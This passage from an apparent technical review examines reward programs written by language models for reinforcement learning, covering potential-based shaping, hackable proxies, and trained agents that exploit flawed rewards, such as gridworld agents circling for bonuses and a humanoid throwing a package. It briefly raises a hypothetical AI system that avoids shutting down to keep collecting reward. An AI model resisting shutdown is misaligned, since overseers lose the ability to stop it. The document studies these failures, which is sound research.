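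The analysis shows that GPT-4 wasn't just copying and that a reward can differ greatly from an expert's and still train a policy with higher fitness, but it doesn't show which reward is closer to the intended objective. The human reward is also a proxy with shaping terms, so a low correlation only means that two proxies differ. They can differ at almost every step and still favor the same policy, because some shaping terms change the reward without changing which policy is best. Since all the data came from training, two rewards that match there could still diverge when conditions change.

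Generated rewards may differ from human-written ones more in their formulas than in what they measure. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from human-written rewards, it outperformed both those rewards and the usual Eureka search on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. In the kettle-pouring task, GPT-4 kept the distances that the human program measured and changed only their formulas and weights.

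### Terms that outlast their program

Eureka rewrites the whole program in every round, so it can lose a good term by accident. This happened when a person was coaching GPT-4 to make a humanoid run upright. GPT-4 had added a penalty for a low torso, then dropped it while fixing a different problem, and the person had to ask for it back. Several newer systems try to preserve good terms. *RF-Agent* (2026), for instance, has a prompt that shows the model several earlier programs and asks it to combine their best terms.

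*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the terms separately from the programs. Each term in the pool has a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose. In every round, the language model can add, delete or revise terms, and the system builds a reward program from up to five of them. If every new version does much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

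Half of each term's weight comes from the language model's judgment and half from how closely the term's value tracked task performance during training. The second half favors proxies because a term gets a high weight if it rises along with success, whether or not it contributed to that success. The calculation doesn't test whether the term would keep rising with success in other conditions.

MLREF's average normalized score was 3.29 on seven tasks that Liu and colleagues class as locomotion, compared with 2.63 for RF-Agent, the next best system. On ten manipulation tasks, MLREF averaged 0.71, compared with 0.66 for Eureka, but MLREF came first on only two of them.

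Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, uses similarity to decide which terms to keep. The language model writes several versions of each term, and the system compares them both as text and by meaning, using a neural network trained on code. Each term then gets an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − max(text similarity, similarity in meaning)

The model rewrites terms with high scores and reuses those with low ones. But the score only measures how closely terms agree, so terms with low scores can still be wrong. GPT-4 wrote nearly the same backwards speed penalty in two of Eureka's printed programs, and a pair like that would score close to 0.

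Mo's system then tunes each term separately, based on how well the agent does on that aspect of the task, and adds the terms back together. It reached a normalized score of 5.62 on the Isaac Gym tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka. Mo's tests don't fully explain this gap. Tuning the terms separately improved the score by 12.4% over tuning them together, and the reported benefit of the similarity check was faster training.

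In both systems, a term can be kept after the program it was written for is discarded, but it is not clear that terms carry over from one task to another. MLREF starts each task with an empty pool. Mo criticizes the duplication of similar rewards across tasks, but the worked example covers only one task, a four-legged robot walking at a set speed.

Text2Reward, from 2023, carries code from one task to another through the library that supplies its worked examples. Xie and colleagues note that the library can grow to include generated programs as well as expert ones. In the programs printed in the paper, the expert program for lifting a cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, while the expert program for moving a cube to a goal gives 5 and 1. The programs that GPT-4 wrote with an example have these pairs swapped, apparently because GPT-4 copied each pair from the expert program for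 the other task.

The program for turning on a faucet also has the 5 and the 1, and it rewards the robot for turning the handle only while the robot is gripping it. Requiring a grip makes sense for cubes, but a robot can turn a faucet by pushing the handle from one side. Neither the expert's program nor the one GPT-4 wrote without an example requires a grip. The program written without an example worked better, and Xie and colleagues say this is because it allows the one-sided push.

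## When a shaping term changes the best policy

Some shaping terms can change how a reward function ranks behaviors, as the grip requirement in the faucet program can. Whether a term can do this depends partly on its mathematical form, and there is a proof that terms of one form can't.

### Potential-based shaping

The proof comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They start with a function Φ that gives every state a score, its potential. In a gridworld, Φ might be higher for squares closer to the goal. Whenever the agent goes from a state s to a state s′, the program adds this amount to the reward:

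F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher score and loses roughly the same amount by moving back. Whatever scores Φ assigns, adding F doesn't change which policies are optimal. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.)

To see why, add up F over three steps, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

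Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by γ, so it cancels. The potentials of all later states except the last cancel in the same way, which is why this is called a telescoping sum. After n steps, the agent's discounted shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The part at the start, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy, because the agent has not done anything yet. The part at the end, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is the dangerous one, since the agent's choices affect where the run ends. If the run goes on forever and the scores are bounded, this part shrinks to zero. If the run can end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain. That includes whatever state the agent is in when time runs out. With this condition in place,

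shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so their whole ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

A potential also removes the incentive to step back and forth, as in Knox's gridworld. In an example from the slides, a bicycle travels along a row of states towards a goal, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1. (A simulated bicycle in a 1998 experiment rode in circles for a similar reason.) If the designer instead gives each state a potential 3 higher than the one before, the step forward still earns 2, but the step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The total is then −2, the same as without shaping.

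*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential-based shaping as the only additive change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in general. Ng and colleagues claim that any other added term may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes something more about the environment. A milestone bonus for DoorKey's key relies on such an assumption, namely that the door is locked. A potential doesn't need this assumption because the cancellation works in any level layout.

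Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called the Q-value, of how much return each action will lead to from each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potential built into its Q-values. A potential can therefore be seen as a first guess about which states are promising. Experience can overrule that guess, whereas with a bonus, experience only confirms that the learner receives it.

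### The open door, worked out

Suppose an agent meets a DoorKey level with the door already open. The direct route to the goal takes 20 steps, and a detour to fetch the key first takes 26. To keep the arithmetic simple, let reaching the goal be worth 1, and let a reward on step t count for 0.99ᵗ of its face value. (The earlier formula for the return starts discounting one step later, which rescales all the totals equally.)

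The direct route is then worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 and the detour 0.99²⁶ = 0.770, so the direct route is the better policy under the sparse reward. A milestone bonus of 0.2 for taking the key on step 5 adds 0.2 × 0.99⁵ = 0.190 to the detour, which raises its value to 0.960 and makes it the better policy.

Here is the same 0.2 as a potential:

```python
def potential(has_key, ended):
    return 0.2 if has_key and not ended else 0.0

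def reward(goal_reward, before, after, ended):
    return (goal_reward
            + 0.99 * potential(after["key"], ended)
            - potential(before["key"], False))
```

The agent receives 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 when it takes the key. It then loses 0.002 on each step it holds the key until the last step, when it loses 0.2 because the potential drops to zero at the end of the episode. After discounting, the gain, the small losses and the final loss total +0.188, −0.034 and −0.154, which add up to zero.

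| Reward program | Direct route | Detour for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0.818 | 0.770 |
| With a 0.2 milestone bonus | 0.818 | 0.960 |
| With 0.2 as a potential | 0.818 | 0.770 |
| With 0.2 as a potential, not reset at the end | 0.818 | 0.923 |

The last row shows that if a programmer forgets the condition on final states, the code still looks potential-based but brings back most of the milestone bonus.

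A smaller bonus would have been safe here. The delay reduces the return by 0.048, so the detour is better only if the bonus is above about 0.05. But the safe amount depends on the level, and someone who tunes the bonus on levels with locked doors has no reason to notice this.

This potential also needs no memory of earlier events, unlike the milestone bonus. An agent that drops the key and picks it up again loses 0.2 and then regains 0.198.

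Bonuses that the agent can collect at every step are worse. The DoorKey program gives 0.02 for each step forward. If the agent walks around a square three steps to a side, three steps in four are forward, so it gets an average reward of 0.015 per step. Doing this forever is worth 0.015 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1.5. An agent that walks to the goal in 20 steps, with the same share of forward steps, collects 0.27 on the way and 0.82 at the goal, for a total of about 1.09. Walking in squares is therefore the better policy, even before any shift. A limit of 640 steps hardly helps, because rewards that late are discounted to almost nothing.

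Forbes and colleagues tested a version of this on DoorKey's 8×8 grid. Their agents got 1 for reaching the goal, plus an exploration bonus that shrank each time the agent revisited a square within an episode. If the bonus is large enough, an agent does better by delaying the goal, because an extra visit adds more reward than the delay takes away. The researchers compared this plain bonus with versions that subtract it later, scaled up to offset the discounting. One version subtracts all the bonuses on the last step of the episode, and others subtract each bonus after one or ten steps. These subtracting versions are all forms of potential-based shaping.

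At one setting (a first-visit bonus of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.995), agents without any bonus never learned the task. Agents with the plain bonus learned it but took 60.5 steps per episode on average. Three of the six potential-based versions reduced this to about 37 steps, a fourth took 51.8, and the other two never learned to reach the goal reliably. All six had the same optimal policy in theory, so the theorem does not predict which of them will reach it within the ten million training steps.

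### Treating means as ends

The forward-step bonus is obviously careless, but even a slight reward for a useful step can make the worst policy optimal, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows. The paper judges a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, rather than by a discounted sum.

The example has three states. The agent starts in the common state, which has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and always leads back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay, which earns −1 per step.

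Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to something valuable. The cycle then earns 21 ÷ 102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. Staying there is better than completing the cycle whenever the instrumental goal's reward is above about 0.2, which is only a hundredth of the terminal goal's reward.

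For the general result, Marklund and colleagues define a mixture of true reward and value. The true reward is r, and V* is the value of a state, meaning how much reward the best policy can expect from there on, relative to its long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The theorem is that if β stays above any fixed minimum, however small, then for large enough M and small enough ε every policy that is optimal for r̂ has a true average reward of −1. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, a β of about 0.06 is enough, so the proxy can be 94% true reward and still make staying put optimal.

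Marklund and colleagues trace this to two properties of the environment. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have a high value and are easy to revisit, but their own reward is well below average. In the example, the agent can spend at most one step in 102 at the terminal goal but nearly all its time at the instrumental goal, so a small reward for the instrumental goal adds up to more than a large reward for the terminal one.

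DoorKey seems to have both properties. The agent can reach the goal only once, because doing so ends the episode, but it can hold the key indefinitely. Claude Haiku 4.5's original program gave a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key. At a discount factor of 0.99, holding it forever is worth 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1, about the same as the reward for reaching the goal. If we ignore the program's other terms, an agent with the key therefore gains almost no extra reward by finishing.

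The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work and expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. "Slight" means small compared with M. In the numerical example, the reward for the instrumental goal has to rise by about 1.2, from −1 to 0.2, which is large compared with the original −1.

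Their evidence from a more complex environment is a video of an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward model. The agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned reward is high as it climbs, and it stays on the top rung instead of going on to the key. They also suggest a more important hypothetical case, in which people want an AI system to shut down. A reward function that conflates means and ends would reward the system for steps toward shutting down, and the system might then stay on to keep collecting that reward.

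The ladder case shows that the problem isn't specific to code. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a robot has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. A person comparing two short runs will probably prefer the one that heads towards the treasure, even if neither gets there. The standard method for learning reward models treats preferences as comparisons of only the rewards within each run, so it fits this preference by assigning reward to the squares near the treasure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by reward plus future value, then with unlimited data the method learns V* itself, up to a constant. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal is optimal under this learned reward whenever M is above about 1 (1.01 if ε is 0.01).

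Ng and colleagues recommended the optimal value function, V*, as a potential, and Klassen notes that it would make every state's optimal value zero, leaving the agent very little to work out. But adding V* directly to the reward can change the best policy, because the program then rewards being in a valuable state rather than moving to a more valuable one. Most of the terms that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka and Text2Reward also reward being in a particular state, such as having a gripper near a handle, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover them.

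### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Adding a potential-based term never makes a reward hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the new reward ranks all policies in the same order as the original. A milestone bonus can make a reward hackable even when the bonus is too small to change the best policy.

In the open-door level, a key bonus of 0.01 raises the detour's score only from 0.770 to 0.780, so the direct route still scores higher. But an agent that takes the direct route 94.5% of the time and otherwise stands still scores 0.773, which beats the detour under the sparse reward and loses to it once the bonus is added. The proxy reverses the ranking of these two policies, so it is hackable, although nobody would expect it to make training go wrong.

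Skalse and colleagues show that practically every proxy is still hackable when one considers only policies within some fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If one can change a policy slightly in every direction, two sets of weights that never disagree about any such change must rank policies the same way.

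However, if there are only finitely many policies to choose from, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, there is always a non-constant proxy that differs from the true reward without reversing its ranking of any two policies. The proxy can differ by giving equal scores to two policies that the true reward scores differently. For example, if the direct route and the detour are the only options, a key bonus below 0.05 doesn't reverse their ranking.

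Skalse and colleagues illustrate such proxies with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Can the proxy reverse a pair? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

Roughly, a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any one of the details it keeps. This condition is hard to check for a robot with many joints and a reward program with five terms. A finite list of policies also does not realistically describe a neural network.

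Skalse and colleagues advise limiting which policies are possible or how hard training optimizes the proxy. They also stress that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A behavior with a low proxy reward and a high true reward also makes a proxy hackable, but this does little harm because training is unlikely to find that behavior.

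### Language-model scores as potentials

If any scores will do as a potential, a language model could supply them, and its mistakes would not matter for the optimal policy. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose this. A language model first splits the task into a list of subgoals, such as fetching the key and then going to the goal. At each step, it rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The rating times a constant c is the potential Φ(s, g), and the shaping term is

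F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Hounwanou and colleagues claim that this preserves the optimal policies however wrong the ratings are, which neither Text2Reward nor Eureka can promise. That is true as long as the subgoal stays the same. But suppose that the subgoal changes from g to h when the agent arrives in state s₂. The steps into and out of s₂ contribute

γ[γΦ(s₂, g) − Φ(s₁, g)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃, h) − Φ(s₂, h)]

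The two scores for s₂ no longer cancel, because one is for the old subgoal and the other for the new one. What remains is

γ²[Φ(s₂, g) − Φ(s₂, h)]

The first score is near its maximum because the agent has just completed g, and the second is probably low because the agent has barely started on h. The remainder is therefore a milestone bonus, a one-time reward for completing a subgoal.

In the open-door level, if c is 0.2 and the model rates each subgoal 1 when complete and 0 otherwise, an agent that takes the key on step 5 receives 0.198 for completing the first subgoal. On the next step, the program uses the score for the second subgoal, which is 0, so nothing offsets the 0.198. The detour is worth 0.770 + 0.188 = 0.958, while the direct route is still worth 0.818. The shaped reward thus favors a policy that isn't optimal for the task, which contradicts the claim.

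The repair is to use the new subgoal g′ in the first part of the term:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The scores then cancel at every step, including the one where the subgoal changes. Hounwanou and colleagues treat the state and subgoal as one larger state in their proof, which requires this corrected term. However, their formula and published algorithm use the old subgoal in both parts.

The error would matter more with a poor plan. On 20 MiniGrid tasks, the language model Qwen-2.5 14B covered 54.8% of the subgoals people had listed and added an average of 5.3 unnecessary ones per plan. The agent could earn another bonus for each unnecessary subgoal it completed. The algorithm also requests a new plan at regular intervals, and every change of subgoal leaves a remainder, positive or negative.

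Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim numerically in a three-state environment with four sets of scores, some of them 20 times as large as the rewards. The optimal policy stayed the same each time. But the check included no changes of subgoal, so it couldn't have revealed the problem. It also seems to leave out the condition on final states. With a score of 1 everywhere and a discount factor of 0.9, they report an optimal value of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the final state's discounted score, which should have been zero.

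Their four sets of scores happened not to expose this problem, but others would. If the final state had a score of −10 and the other states 0, finishing the task would be worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2. Staying at the start forever, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, would be worth −1, so the best policy would be never to finish.

The DoorKey experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers turned the shaping off. Rating every state would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they tested only the list of subgoals. The agent never advanced past the first subgoal because the model's wording didn't match the phrases the program used to recognize a completed one.

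### Potentials learned from images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid the problem of changing subgoals by using a single goal throughout. They show a small vision language model two pictures of a robot and ask which is closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score from these answers, as in a learned reward model. They map the score to a range of 0 to 0.9 and use it as the potential, which is set to zero for final states. The upper limit keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

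Müller and Kudenko compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score itself as the reward. RL-VLM-F was meant for tasks with no other reward, so they added the sparse task reward to it to make the comparison fair. Both methods used the same kind of answers from the same models, so the comparison is close to a direct test of rewarding a state against rewarding a change. They trained each method five times on each of seven simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or a microwave, and measured performance by the sparse task reward.

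The models picked the right image only 48% to 75% of the time, and always picking the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whichever order the images came in.

Agents still learned faster with the potential-based version than with the sparse reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the two where the model did no better than chance. Adding the score directly worked about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. Müller and Kudenko attribute this interference to labeling errors that create wrong incentives. Marklund and colleagues' example suggests that even correct labels could cause problems, because a score for being near the goal also rewards the robot for staying there.

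The most direct test replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer, so the potential led the robot away from the goal. On a door-opening task, the robot learned more slowly at first than with the sparse reward alone, but it still learned to open the door and did better by the end. Müller and Kudenko think that even misleading scores may have made the robot explore more.

The potential changes during training as the network gets more answers. The method therefore recalculates all stored rewards with the newest scores, so both potentials in each shaping term always come from the same version of the network. The optimal policy stays the same, but the agent has to learn from rewards that keep changing, which Müller and Kudenko acknowledge may slow it down.

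### What a potential cannot repair

By the theorem, adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the optimal policies of the original reward unchanged, even if that reward is wrong. In the kettle task from Eureka's tests, success means only that the spout is near the bucket, so holding the kettle there without pouring is optimal. It would still be optimal with the shaping term, and the robot may learn to do it faster.

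Potentials also can't encode a preference for one behavior over another. Designers often penalize effort or jerky movement because they want different behavior, not just faster learning. If such a penalty were rewritten as a potential, it would cancel out over each episode, and the total reward would no longer favor smooth movement. The designer still has to decide which terms only help learning and which are part of the task, and the names in a generated program don't always make this clear.

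Finally, the theorem is about how a reward ranks policies, but training may stop at a policy that isn't the best one. One of Forbes and colleagues' potential-based versions took about 40% longer to reach the goal than the best versions, although all of them had the same optimal policy. The gap between the learned policy and the optimal one widens when the levels change after training. In levels with locked doors, an agent learns to get the key whether its program uses a bonus or a potential, and it may keep fetching keys when the door is open. With the potential, the program still ranks the direct route first when the door is open, so the detour would be the agent's error rather than the program's.

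## Misbehaviour observed in agents trained on generated rewards

Researchers have observed agents misbehaving after training on generated reward programs, whereas the detour for the key was calculated. Wang and colleagues trained agents on 13 tasks and examined their failures under the same conditions as in training. Goal misgeneralization requires a shift in conditions, so it can't explain these failures, and each failing agent either had a faulty reward program or didn't learn.

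Nine of the tasks are MiniGrid gridworlds, including two sizes of DoorKey. In the other four, a simulated arm reaches for a target or a simulated body runs or hops. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs for the main experiment.

### Bonuses that swamp the task

One of the most damaging faults is reward flooding, Wang and colleagues' term for a bonus given at every step that outweighs the reward for finishing. In their main example, the DoorKey agent walked in circles because it received a reward of 0.02 for each forward step.

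The paper also describes this bonus as a reward for every forward action. If that is literally true, an agent could have collected it at every step by pushing against a wall, so walking in circles was not the best way to exploit the program.

Haiku wrote per-step bonuses although the prompt asked for one-time bonuses and advised against continuous ones. The program that paid 0.01 per step for holding the key is an example. Agents solved 29% of episodes in a trial run of 500 episodes with this program. Haiku then revised it three times:

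- The first revision removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for getting further to the right than before. Success in the trial run rose to 67%.
- The second raised the milestone bonuses to 0.5 and added more bonuses for exploring. Success rose to 78%.
- The third removed the continuous exploration bonuses and added a penalty for going 60 steps without moving on. After full training, agents solved 99% of episodes.

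The bonus for moving right is a proxy too. It presumably helped because the goal in DoorKey is always in the right-hand room, and it would mislead an agent in a mirrored level. But the agent can collect it only once per column, so it can't be farmed like the bonus for stepping forward.

### Misread interfaces and weak bonuses

Another common fault is that the language model misunderstands the environment. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 2 for stepping forward. Haiku sometimes mistook these numbers for compass directions. A program meant to reward moving up, for example, could instead reward turning on the spot.

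Haiku also invented fields that the environment doesn't provide. Such mistakes may not cause a crash. The DoorKey program that Wang and colleagues print looks up the environment's messages with a default value, so if the messages didn't exist, it would get an empty string and never give the bonuses that depend on them. Testing whether code runs catches a different set of mistakes. In a later experiment, the validator rejected none of Haiku's attempts but rejected 29 by DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly because it couldn't find a function in the answer or because the code imported forbidden modules.

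In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and open a locked room, and the environment describes events in short messages. These messages were correct, but average success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% when Wang and colleagues removed them. They think some messages reported progress with irrelevant objects, which led Haiku to write overly specific rewards. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five runs per condition and results on this task were very uneven.

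A third fault is weak shaping, in which the bonuses are too small to guide learning. This isn't misspecification, because the program can still give its highest reward for finishing the task, but the agent doesn't learn how to finish it.

Wang and colleagues labeled 49 programs that had gone through revision by type of fault. They attributed 23 to flooding, 17 to misunderstandings and only one to weak shaping. The other eight were mixed or had no clear fault. Misunderstandings were more common in the gridworlds, and flooding was more common in the simulated-body tasks. These counts are at best a rough guide, because the sample leaves out programs that never needed revision and the researchers assigned the labels themselves.

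Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same programs. It recognized all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding. This is a little surprising, since a bonus given at every step seems easier to spot than a misunderstanding. The model may have had difficulty judging whether the bonus was large enough to matter, which depends on the episode length and on what else the program rewards.

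### How well the agents did

The table shows average success rates for some of the tasks over the last 100 training episodes. Each figure comes from ten runs. In the columns for generated rewards, each run used its own reward program.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | After revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
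| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms (find a goal) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

The small DoorKey is the clearest case of harm. Agents solve it almost every time without shaping, but Haiku's first attempts lowered the average success rate to 85.3%. In FourRooms, every kind of shaping, including human-written shaping, did worse than none. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonuses interfered with exploration there.

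The 58.3% success rate on the large DoorKey is an average of very different results. The standard deviation is 47 percentage points, close to the maximum possible, so most programs must have led to either near-perfect success or near-total failure. The variation came from the programs rather than from luck in training. Success varied by only 0.3 points when the researchers trained agents on one program with ten different random seeds, but by 47.5 points when they kept the seed and changed the program.

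### Does revision fix the programs?

In the main experiment, Haiku could revise each program up to three times. After each trial run, it received the success rate, the average reward and a diagnosis, such as a warning about reward hacking. These revisions raised the success rate on the large DoorKey from 58.3% to 97.6%. Agents without shaping reached only 4.7% with the same total number of training episodes, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

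The diagnosis may not explain the improvement either. When Haiku received only the numbers and a request to improve the program, success was 68.6% on the large DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without a diagnosis, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining difference from the full method was within the noise. Writing three independent programs and keeping the best also came close to the full method on DoorKey, at 92.3%.

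This suggests that Haiku mainly needed to know about the mistakes in advance, which Wang and colleagues tested more directly. They wrote a longer prompt that documents the whole interface, explains the action numbers and warns against repeated rewards. Using this prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5, the larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, they compared a single attempt with revision on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

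Ten pairs of runs per comparison can detect only large effects when results vary this much, so revision may still help somewhat. But the large gains in the table depend on a first attempt made with a less informative prompt. They are also hard to reproduce in KeyCorridor, where diagnosis and revision reached 86.7% in the main experiment but 46.5% in a separate comparison with the same number of calls to Haiku. In that comparison, a small search that revised the better of two programs without any diagnosis reached 61.7%, although its lead over diagnosis and revision was also within the noise.

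The diagnoses themselves can reduce success. The method flags reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The circling agent meets these conditions, but so does an agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door and hasn't yet reached the goal. Removing this rule raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, though each figure comes from only three runs.

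The rule made no sense for the running and hopping tasks, which have no definition of success. Their success rate was always zero while the average reward was about 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round, and Haiku responded by removing terms that were working. High reward with low success is good evidence of misspecification only if the measure of success is sound and the agent has had time to learn.

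### The humanoid that threw the package

A policy can also complete a task in a way that its designer didn't want. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* by comparing Eureka with their own system, RDA, which watches the trained robot. Both used GPT-5 to write the programs, with the same instructions and training budget, so they differed mainly in the feedback GPT-5 received. In Eureka, this was the success rate and statistics for each reward term.

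RDA's programs have one term per subtask. After training, GPT-5 looks at images from three episodes per policy, together with the reward values, and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, giving a reason. The policy with the highest average wins the round. GPT-5 then rewrites the most problematic subtask, if there is one, and changes the code to match. A search has five rounds, with four programs per round for the ManiSkill tasks and eight for HumanoidBench.

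Lee and colleagues used 12 tasks from ManiSkill, in which robot arms do short tabletop jobs such as stacking cubes or plugging in a charger, and four longer tasks from HumanoidBench, in which a humanoid has to use its whole body. They measured success with the simulators' own tests. To measure alignment, or how closely the behavior follows the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 watch five videos per policy and grade each one four times on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the paper, they divided the average grade by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score. Some scores are close to 0, however, so the lowest grade apparently counts as 0.

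| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, with shaping | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Reward for success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

One HumanoidBench task instructed the humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. It succeeded 95% of the time by the simulator's test, which only checks whether the package is close enough to the target. Its alignment score was 0.29. Eureka's feedback does not distinguish a thrown package from a pushed one, so the search had no basis for rejecting the reward program.

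RDA's humanoid had a similar problem at first. It leaned its torso against the package and shoved, which earned full success and an alignment score of about 0.30. GPT-5 noticed in the images that the hands were barely involved, and made this change (simplified):

```python
contact = min(left_hand_contact, right_hand_contact)

forward_reward = forward_speed_score * contact   # was: forward_speed_score
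progress_reward = closeness_to_target * contact  # was: closeness_to_target
```

If one hand has a contact score of 0.5 and the other 0.1, the humanoid now gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the package. By the end of the search, the alignment score had risen to about 0.68. On this task and the charger task together, adding image analysis to Eureka accounted for most of the improvement in alignment, from 0.35 to 0.82.

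The new condition is still a proxy, because the printed code calculates "contact" from the distance between the hand and the center of the package's rear face. A hand hovering 5 cm behind the center scores 0.77, while a hand pressed flat against the package 20 cm to the side scores 0.36.

In the same episode, a humanoid got the package near the target by step 312, then stayed pressed against it in a crouch until step 499, collecting rewards for being close. The simulator never registered a success. The record doesn't show whether the humanoid couldn't finish or had too little to gain by finishing.

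A student project at Stanford found a clearer case in a task where a robot arm slides an object to a target. The first reward GPT-4o wrote had no bonus for success, and the total reward per episode had a correlation of only 0.28 with success. A revised version raised the correlation to 0.87 and the success rate from 14% to 64%.

### How far to trust the alignment scores

The paper includes frames of the package being thrown, so the evidence for that incident doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's judgment. The averages do depend on it, and Lee and colleagues report no human ratings. In the racing experiments described earlier, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on only 63% of pairs when judging from video alone.

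The basketball task, in which the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket, gives a reason to doubt the alignment scores. RDA's policies got a perfect alignment score of 1.00 but never made a basket, while Eureka's got 0.50 and succeeded a third of the time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the reward for catching kept the humanoid from exploring throws. The grading instructions reserve the top grade for videos in which every goal is achieved, so GPT-4.1 probably graded RDA's policies too high. Without this task, RDA's lead over Eureka in alignment on HumanoidBench shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

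The design of the comparison also favors RDA. RDA selects policies using one OpenAI model's evaluation of images, and another OpenAI model then grades the videos. Eureka selects policies by success, and it had the higher success rate on HumanoidBench. Each system did better on the kind of measure it selected for, as one would expect even if neither measure were very good.

### Human-written rewards misbehave too

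These results do not show that language models write worse rewards than people do. On the tabletop tasks, Eureka's programs beat the benchmark's shaped rewards on both success rate and alignment score. In a task where the robot rolls a ball to a target, the human-written reward led to a success rate of 0.37 and an alignment score of 0.04, compared with 0.97 and 1.00 for Eureka. In the gridworlds, people's programs were as poor as Haiku's first attempts in KeyCorridor and slightly worse in FourRooms.

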